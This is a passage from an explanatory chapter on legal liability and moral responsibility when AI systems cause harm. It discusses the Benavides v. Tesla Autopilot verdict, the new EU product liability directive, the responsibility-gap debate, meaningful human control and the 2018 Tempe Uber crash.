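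Insurers, like other assessors, have difficulty telling a careful developer from a careless one, because a new software version has almost no record of claims. A bad update can also put the same fault in 10,000 cars overnight, so an insurer that covers the whole fleet may receive many large claims at once. This risk hardly exists with human drivers, because one driver's mistake does not make other drivers more likely to make it the same day.

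### Three kinds of defect

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the firm's conduct. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly welded bracket. This category seldom helps plaintiffs challenge software, because every car receives an identical copy. A warning defect means the maker failed to tell users about a danger. A design defect means the product is too dangerous even when the factory makes it as planned.

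Courts use two tests for design defects, and Florida uses both, as Tesla (2025) explains in a motion discussed below. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This test suits an opaque system because people can expect a car to avoid a pedestrian in plain view without examining its neural network. The test gives less guidance when the pedestrian is hidden behind a van, because people have no settled expectation of what a driverless car should do in that situation.

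The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The claimant usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost, so the test resembles Hand's formula.

An alternative network is hard to judge this way. The detector in the earlier safety case missed 30 of 50 partly hidden pedestrians and 10 of the other 9,950. An alternative network that missed 15 of the hidden pedestrians and 40 of the others would have been more likely to save this claimant, but it would have missed 55 people in total instead of 40. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the alternative is more dangerous overall. A claimant does better to propose a design that keeps the same network but changes something else, such as the car's speed past parked vehicles.

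### Benavides v. Tesla

Claimants used this approach in the leading American case. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Its speed limit on that kind of road was 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

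The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. It gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes. But the claimants' own expert never firmly concluded that the car should have braked automatically.

The court let the case go to trial largely because of two other design features, which Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes. First, drivers could engage Autopilot outside its operational design domain. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. Second, the monitoring of drivers was weak. After repeated inattention the car locked the driver out of Autopilot, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had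 been locked out 23 times in three months, including once on the fatal journey. An expert for the claimants thought a longer lock-out would have prevented the crash.

The judge rejected the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, according to the defence law firm WSHB. At trial, the claimants also argued that automatic braking should have covered obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee alone had caused it. McGee had admitted that he would have avoided the SUV if he had been watching the road.

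In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The $23.1 million is 33% of the $70 million at which the jury valued Angulo's losses. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for serious misconduct. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

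Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) describes its arguments to the federal appeals court in November. The award is therefore not final, and the punitive damages look more vulnerable than the compensation. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation and that a state appeals court rejected them on very similar evidence earlier in 2025.

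The verdict does not establish how a court would judge a faulty neural network. The road restriction and the lock-out were ordinary design choices, and a juror could understand them and the proposed alternatives. Autopilot also left a human driver responsible for the car. A pedestrian who sues over a driverless car will have no driver like McGee to share the blame, but she may also have no simple design rule to criticise.

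### The new EU directive

The European Union has tried to make such claims easier to prove. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Liability under the directive is strict, so a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

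The directive defines software as a product, settling an old dispute, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was an update under the manufacturer's control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

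The new rules on evidence matter most for an opaque system. A pedestrian who has enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of the manufacturer's relevant evidence, such as driving logs and test results. The court can require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form. It must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
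- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary conditions or foreseeable use

Another presumption applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The pedestrian then has to show only that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely, and the court presumes what she could not prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

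This would help the pedestrian considerably, because she could point to recordings in which the network detected her late and leave the manufacturer to explain them. It would help a sepsis patient less. Disclosure would show what the AI Clinician recommended, but many patients die of sepsis even with good treatment, and doctors disagree about the right doses, so the patient's family could have trouble showing that a defect or a causal link was even likely.

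Statistical evidence may help some claimants. In *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 judgment summarised by Chambers, the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a product group that failed much more often than normal. It decided that such devices could count as defective without proof of a fault in the particular patient's device. By analogy, a claimant could use a software version's record if that version had caused far more injuries than comparable ones, but most versions will have too short a record to show this.

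The directive also differs from Florida law in that it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party contributed to the harm. If a case like *Benavides* arose under the directive and the court found a defect, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation rather than 33%, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

### Uneven national laws and a withdrawn directive

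Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A Mondaq commentary by the law firm Jones Day found that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers and safety authorities. Third parties can refuse to reveal their trade secrets without the court presuming a defect.

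The drafts also differ over the development-risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Germany and Sweden keep it, but Finland's draft omits it, as the directive permits. The defence could be important for learned components. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have predicted that its detector would miss a man carrying a mattress. The claimant would reply that anyone could have discovered this by showing the detector a picture of such a man. The directive seems to favour the claimant, because its test is whether existing knowledge allowed the defect to be discovered. It also counts knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer that keeps updating its cars cannot rely only on what researchers knew when it sold them.

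Products on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for some years (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). According to Jones Day, a substantial later modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

The EU also planned a law for claims based on fault, such as a claim against a hospital that used an AI system carelessly. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, this AI Liability Directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so claimants who sue for negligence depend on national rules of evidence.

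Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability legislation, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. The Act sets duties for providers but gives an injured person no right to compensation. A product's breach of the Act's safety requirements could support the presumption of defect, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the chain of firms that build and use an AI system.

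### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still reflects the older European rules. In *Product liability*, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes extending strict liability to software and AI systems and allowing courts to presume a defect in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027, with a final report due in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate.

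Crash victims in Britain need this reform less than patients harmed by medical software do. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already lets crash victims claim from the vehicle's insurer, while patients have no equivalent. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. It has to prove the defect, but it can afford experts and has experience from other claims.

In the United States, liability remains mainly a matter for state courts. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to prepare safety cases. The bill mainly aims to regulate vehicles before crashes happen, but claimants' lawyers would want to see the safety cases after a crash.

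### What compliance with a standard proves

A manufacturer that has followed ISO 26262 or UL 4600 has useful evidence that it took care, but it can still lose in court. In 1932, Hand decided a case in which two tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but he wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what reasonable care requires. Tesla's argument that it met or exceeded industry standards did not persuade the *Benavides* jury.

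Compliance with government rules carries more weight. Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with the relevant government safety rules, though a claimant can rebut the presumption. Under federal law, complying with a federal vehicle standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. A manufacturer also has little to comply with when no federal standard sets a required level of performance, as with pedestrian detectors.

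Under EU law, breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, but compliance is only one of the circumstances a court considers. Compliance gives a manufacturer a complete defence only if it caused the defect. The Law Commission proposes a similar approach to products that regulators have approved. Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) explains that a product's earlier risk-benefit assessment would make a claim harder but would not bind the court, because the assessment might have relied on incomplete or inaccurate information.

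A safety case can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose the developers recorded that their detector missed 60% of partly hidden pedestrians and accepted this as a remaining risk. They can use the record to show that they examined the problem and had reasons for their choice, but an injured pedestrian can use it to show that they knew about the risk. In experiments with mock jurors, published in 2000, W. Kip Viscusi found that companies that had carefully weighed costs against lives could face harsher punishment than companies that had not. A firm that follows the Hand formula has to make this comparison, so it may be creating evidence against itself.

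Such a firm has a reason not to write down its doubts, and omitting them would undermine the honest counter-arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby want in safety cases. Legislators could bar courts from using safety cases as evidence. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages claims, partly to protect its investigations. But a similar rule for safety cases would deprive victims of some of the best evidence about an opaque system, and the EU's rules favour disclosure. A more limited rule could let victims use the technical findings but not cite an honest list of remaining risks as proof of recklessness.

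### Rival remedies

Widen and Koopman want courts to treat driving software as a "computer driver". This legal fiction gives the software the same duty of care as a human driver and makes the manufacturer pay when the software breaches that duty. The pedestrian would use video and the car's logs to compare the car's behaviour with that of a reasonable driver, and would not need to explain how the network works. This matters most for ordinary injuries. If her losses are $60,000 and an expert analysis of the software would cost $300,000, she cannot sensibly bring a product liability claim.

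In the Santa Monica crash, the manufacturer could cite the car's fast braking, but the court would also ask whether a careful driver would have approached a school at 17 mph. Comparison with a careful driver works less well for mistakes that no human makes or precautions that only a machine could take. A court that required only human levels of care might excuse a car's failure to use a sensor that works in the dark.

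The "tech neutrality" of Burton and colleagues is broader, because it applies to any employer that replaces staff with software. A neutral law would give the patient a claim against the hospital whenever the same advice from a human colleague would have been negligent. As with the computer driver, this rule needs a human standard for comparison, and for sepsis that standard is disputed.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin instead argue in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) that once highly automated cars are common, deciding whether someone was negligent or a car was defective will be expensive and serve little purpose. Under their proposal, "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", manufacturers would finance compensation for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of these cars, and victims would give up ordinary lawsuits. Bearing these costs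 would give manufacturers a reason to look for any precaution worth taking, including those a court would never think of.

The phrase "arising from" would need careful limits. In most of the Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. If Waymo had to pay for these crashes without recovering anything from the other drivers' insurers, it would bear costs that better software could do little to reduce.

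Compensation funds pay injured people regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand pays accident victims from a public scheme and largely bars them from suing. Since the late 1980s, the United States has used a tax on each dose to compensate people injured by certain vaccines. It created the scheme after lawsuits had led some manufacturers to leave the market. The new EU directive lets member states use funds, preferably without public money, when no firm is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. A fund pays reliably, but financing it with a flat levy gives a careful manufacturer no advantage over a careless one. Charging each manufacturer according to its injury record would restore some incentive to be careful, although a small firm would have too few injuries to set a reliable rate.

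The next table applies these remedies to a pedestrian who steps from behind a parked van and cannot avoid a driverless delivery car.

| Remedy | What has to be decided | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computer driver | Would a reasonable driver have passed the van more slowly? | The manufacturer, if so |
| Tech neutrality | Would the delivery company have been liable for a human driver? | The delivery company, if so |
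| Enterprise responsibility | Did the injury arise from the car's operation? | The manufacturers |
| Compensation fund | Is this an injury that the fund covers? | Everyone who pays the levy |

Under the first two remedies, court judgments would gradually establish how fast a car may pass a van. The other two would pay the pedestrian sooner but leave that question to manufacturers and regulators. Quick and certain payment probably matters more to a person with serious injuries, which is a good argument for Britain's arrangement, where the insurer pays first and can argue about the defect afterwards.

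### Does liability make products safer?

The theory is persuasive, but the evidence is mixed and none of it concerns learned components. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that road deaths rose when some American states limited drivers' liability for crashes. A later study by Paul Heaton and Eric Helland found no such effect. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable harm in hospitals increased after states capped the damages patients could win. This suggests that liability had encouraged care, though hospital staff can respond to incentives in ways that a trained network cannot.

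Small aircraft provide evidence in the other direction. In 1994, Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that an aircraft became less likely to crash once it passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation. Drivers using assistance systems such as Autopilot could respond the same way. The finding is less relevant to robotaxis, whose passengers can do almost nothing to prevent a crash.

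Tesla argues that the *Benavides* verdict will discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the same argument for business groups in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. An association of claimants' lawyers replies that liability rewards safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). All three have an interest in the result.

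Independent research gives some support to both sides. Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that product innovation was higher where liability costs were moderate and lower where they were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits alarmed the firms that supplied the plastics for them. Liability could have a similar effect on small companies that supply software to larger manufacturers. The EU directive partly addresses this risk by letting a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small software supplier, though the victim can still sue that supplier.

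The concern that liability discourages safer products is strongest where human drivers pay too little for the deaths they cause. Suppose human drivers on some routes kill ten people a year and their insurance pays $100,000 for each death, or $1 million in total. An automated fleet on the same routes kills three, but its wealthy manufacturer pays $13 million for each, or $39 million. The safer fleet therefore has a much larger bill, and some of its services may never start. Reducing what the manufacturer pays would remove that disadvantage but would also weaken its incentive to prevent the three deaths. Raising the insurance that human drivers must carry would make the comparison fairer without weakening that incentive.

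Tesla's version of the concern is weaker for two of the three alleged defects. To avoid a similar verdict, a manufacturer could keep its steering system off unsuitable roads and lock out inattentive drivers for longer, without removing a safety feature. Tesla's argument is stronger on the third allegation, that the car should have braked for obstacles outside its lane, because a firm might hesitate to offer limited automatic braking if juries penalised it for not doing more.

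Lawsuits are also slow. The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. A manufacturer may replace its driving software many times in that time. An insurer that can assess each new version could change the premium within months, but it would need evidence about rare failures, and developers themselves find that evidence hard to produce.

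## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm

A court can order a manufacturer to pay an injured pedestrian even if nobody did anything wrong. Her family may still want to know whether anyone deserves blame, who must explain the crash and who must prevent the next one. Philosophers have argued about these questions for more than twenty years.

### Matthias's argument

The two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle. A driver who has his first ever seizure at the wheel is not to blame, because he lacks control. Nor is a nurse who unknowingly injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle, unless she should have noticed the mistake.

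Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody meets these conditions for some of the actions of machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, he thinks, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because the user can then predict what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the user is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines upset this division, in five steps:

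1. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program, but can only test a neural network from the outside.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use gets part of its behaviour from its surroundings, which the programmer does not control.
3. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so its makers have to permit some mistakes.
4. People often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has better information than they do.
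5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

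The lift example is weaker than it first appears. The manufacturer could not have known that this executive would be stranded that day, but it could easily have foreseen that a lift designed to minimise the average wait would sometimes make one person wait far too long. An engineer could have added a rule to send a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out a particular error, but people routinely blame drivers on statistical grounds. They blame someone who speeds through fog because he knows the risk is high, even though he does not know whether he will hit anyone.

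The second and third steps also fit many current systems poorly. The AI Clinician learned from a fixed set of hospital records, and a car's detector can keep the same weights until its developers release an update. Developers can therefore test the exact version they release. Such testing restores some of their knowledge and control, though the network is still opaque and tests rarely expose uncommon failures.

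The fifth step is a problem for the conclusion. If a firm uses a machine because its benefits outweigh its expected errors, somebody has made a decision with foreseeable consequences. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait. Much of the later debate is about whether blame for taking the risk is enough, or whether somebody must also be to blame for the particular harm.

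### Is there really a gap?

Burton and colleagues point out that the knowledge condition does not excuse negligent ignorance. Developers who never tested their detector on partly hidden pedestrians cannot defend themselves by saying they did not know it would miss such pedestrians. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies similar reasoning to managers and regulators. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough can be culpable for that decision.

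Blame can also be spread across an organisation. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If several people each made a small mistake, each deserves some blame, even if investigators struggle to work out how much. There is a true responsibility gap only when everyone did their job well and nobody deserves blame, but an opaque system makes it easier for a firm to claim that nobody was at fault when several people were.

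A firm can accept some responsibility in advance. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. A promise like this can settle who pays and who must answer questions, but it cannot make anyone at fault for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

Some philosophers see no serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) observe that bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for robots whose makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows and have not exposed anyone to an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry that the proposal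 lets technical experts set the standard for their own work. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors do this in negligence cases.

Lauritz Munch and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that responsibility gaps can be valuable, partly because they spare people unfair blame. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, share the concern about unfair blame but want to clarify and narrow the gaps, so that organisations can learn from accidents.

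The comparison with bridges seems right for a crash that happens despite careful work. But no one can tell whether the work was careful without an investigation, and assuming that AI crashes are nobody's fault would discourage investigation.

### Blame, explanation and amends

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be absent.

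| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Several firms contribute to a crash that none of them could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she recommends a treatment, because she followed opaque software |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | A road authority approves a car using test results that the supplier keeps secret |
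| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm before it happens | An engineer believes that pedestrian safety is another team's job |

A duty to make amends is different again. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people would try to comfort him, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. He might reasonably visit the family or offer help without admitting fault. A firm whose car injures someone can likewise owe that person an apology, an honest account of what happened and repairs to its software, as well as any compensation the law requires.

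Explainable AI helps with only part of this. If specialists take six months to work out why a network missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family gets an explanation, but nobody had that knowledge in time to prevent the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a manager can be culpable for releasing a system nobody can explain if she understood its limits.

### Meaningful human control

Designers can try to prevent these gaps. One approach, meaningful human control, began in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to keep control of attacks. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing.

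Tracking means that the system, including the people and organisations around the machine, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. This does not require anyone to hold the controls. A driverless car could satisfy the condition in a dedicated lane with clear signs, because it would encounter little there that it could not interpret.

Good average performance does not prove that a system is tracking the relevant facts. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. It learned to recognise snow, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Engineers could make tracking a design requirement by listing the facts that ought to change the system's behaviour and testing pairs of situations that differ in only one of them. A car should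 pass a parked van more slowly when children are leaving a nearby school than when the school is empty. It should also brake for a pedestrian whether or not she is on a marked crossing.

The AI Clinician would fail some of these tests on its own, because its data do not show whether a patient is visibly swollen with fluid. The doctor and the software together can still satisfy the condition if the doctor notices the swelling and overrules the software's advice.

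Somebody also has to choose whose reasons count. A passenger who is late for work, a delivery company and a child on the pavement have different reasons for wanting a car to go faster or slower. A system could track the delivery company's reasons perfectly and still drive too fast.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who both understands what it can and cannot do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a possible failure in which managers or designers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but lack the skill.

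As a design requirement, tracing would mean naming a person before release and checking that she can explain the system's known weaknesses, such as failing to detect 60% of partly hidden pedestrians. She would also need the authority to stop the release. A signature from someone without that knowledge or authority would not meet the requirement.

Neither condition has a defined threshold, so engineers still have to decide how many pairs of situations to test and how much the named person must understand.

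### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The speed limit was 45 mph, and the nearest marked crossing was 360 feet away.

According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle and then reclassified her several times. Ryan and colleagues explain that each change erased the information about her path, so the software could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

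The distances below assume a steady 43 mph. The third row uses the half-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking from the earlier residential street example.

| Time before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 108 metres | The radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | 108 to 23 metres | The software repeatedly changes its classification |
| 1.9 seconds | 36 metres | Last chance to stop the car before it reaches her |
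| 1.2 seconds | 23 metres | The software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow |

Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they built in the one-second wait after the software recognised the emergency to let the system check the danger or the operator take over. KPBS (2019) reports that they had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

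The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also attributes the crash partly to Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Streetsblog adds that the test team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and that five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

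In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of the responsibility gap Matthias had in mind. Although nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, Uber could have foreseen that somebody would eventually cross a city road away from a crossing and that a lone operator might stop paying attention.

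### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

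The legal outcome in Tempe fits this description, because prosecutors charged only the operator. The part about control fits less well, because her job was to watch the road, and she could have watched it and braked. She therefore deserved some blame, even though Uber had made her mistake more likely and its consequences worse.

Her blame does not reduce Uber's, because two parties can both be fully to blame for the same death, even though a jury may divide compensation so that a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also assign some responsibility to Uber, for testing unfinished features on public roads, and to Arizona's authorities, who had allowed the tests because they hoped to attract technology companies. Uber and the authorities also owed the family and the public an explanation.

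Assigning blame within Uber is harder. Ryan and colleagues hold the company morally responsible for its poor safety culture but hesitate to hold it responsible for its inadequate risk analysis. The staff were under pressure to deliver, and the company discouraged them from raising safety concerns, so their failure to analyse the risks adequately may not have been fully voluntary.

### How well people supervise automation

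An operator deserves less blame for failing at a task that most people would find very difficult. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

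This makes Uber's arrangement look worse, because even a camera that checked the operator's gaze might not have been enough. But it does not excuse the operator, because most of the attentive drivers in the experiment avoided a crash. Supervising a test car for months may be harder than supervising one for half an hour. If the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an operator covers 100 miles per shift, she will see one about every 100 shifts.

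Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often real software gives bad advice. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, doctors filtered out much of the bad advice, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how the software presents its suggestions.

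To establish human control, a hospital needs evidence that doctors in its own wards notice when the software is wrong, in the time they have. Giving a doctor the final say is not enough on its own.

### Deciding on the right behaviour in advance

Burton and colleagues suggest using reflective equilibrium to decide what a system should do. The philosopher John Rawls developed this method for reasoning about ethics. People begin with judgements about particular cases, compare them with general principles and factual beliefs, and revise any of these until they fit together.

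Suppose a design team starts with the principle that a car may drive at the speed limit if it detects nobody ahead. The team then considers a van parked near a school and judges that 17 mph would be too fast when children are going home. It revises the principle to require that the car always be able to stop for someone who might step out. But the car would then have to slow to a crawl past every parked van at midnight, which the team thinks is excessive. The team might settle on a rule that sets the speed by how likely pedestrians are, with 10 mph near schools at busy times. It would then test this rule against other cases.

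For driving, Burton and colleagues want a mixed group of people who understand the technology and city traffic and would not profit from any particular answer. Simulations would search for difficult situations and replay them with small variations to help the group find where its judgements change. For the AI Clinician, a similar group could discuss which parts of a patient's history matter and how busy doctors might misuse the system's advice.

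The procedure helps developers know more about what they intend the system to do, which makes it fairer to hold them responsible for it. However, two groups could reach different but internally consistent conclusions, and a group without parents or wheelchair users might overlook something important to them. Burton and colleagues recommend regulatory oversight and time limits on the process, but they do not report a trial of the procedure. Developers must also implement even a good decision about passing speeds in software, and a learned component may not follow it.

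### Assigning roles before deployment

Ryan and colleagues offer a method for working out who should do what. Each entry in their model has the form

Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)

The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The model also includes the kind of responsibility, because a person's role, causal contribution, legal liability and moral responsibility may all differ. For example, an AI system that causes a collision cannot deserve blame for it.

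A team first lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved in operating the product, with their tasks and the information they use. It then adds the developers and suppliers whose work affects those tasks and draws the connections in a diagram. Finally, it checks each task against a list of guidewords, such as "missing", "late", "overloaded" and "misassigned". For the Uber car, the team would ask under "late" whether a collision warning left the operator time to act, and under "missing" who was checking that she was watching the road.

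These questions are easy to think of after a crash, as the researchers acknowledge, so they also applied the method to software they were developing to predict complications of diabetes. They found that nobody had been assigned to check the software tools used to build it. Many of the proposed safeguards also depended on the doctor, who would have to spot wrong predictions, interpret the software's explanations and discuss the results with the patient. This could overload her and make her a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for risks that other people created.

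The evidence for the method is still limited, because the researchers analysed their own product and validation so far consists mainly of expert review. They have no firm criteria for deciding who is morally responsible, so two teams could draw the same diagram and disagree about blame. The method still seems useful for finding neglected or unrealistic tasks, which requires less agreement about ethics.

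### After an event nobody foresaw

Suppose a developer uses both methods conscientiously, but a car hits a cyclist because low sun reflects off a mirrored lorry. Nobody had considered this situation, so the design team never discussed it and no task in the responsibility model covers it. Burton and colleagues accept that reflective equilibrium during design does not settle who is responsible for harm from later events.

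The team can discuss the case afterwards and decide what future versions should do, but the original designers did not know what the team learned later. The responsibility model can specify who must preserve the data, who must decide whether to stop the fleet, and who must speak to the cyclist. It can also help investigators check whether everyone did their job. If everyone did, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the danger, nobody deserves blame, even if someone was named as responsible in advance.

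If the developer has the recordings from the first crash but keeps the fleet running without investigating them, and a second cyclist is hit in the same way, it can no longer say that nobody could have known about the danger.

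## Which risks may be imposed on the public

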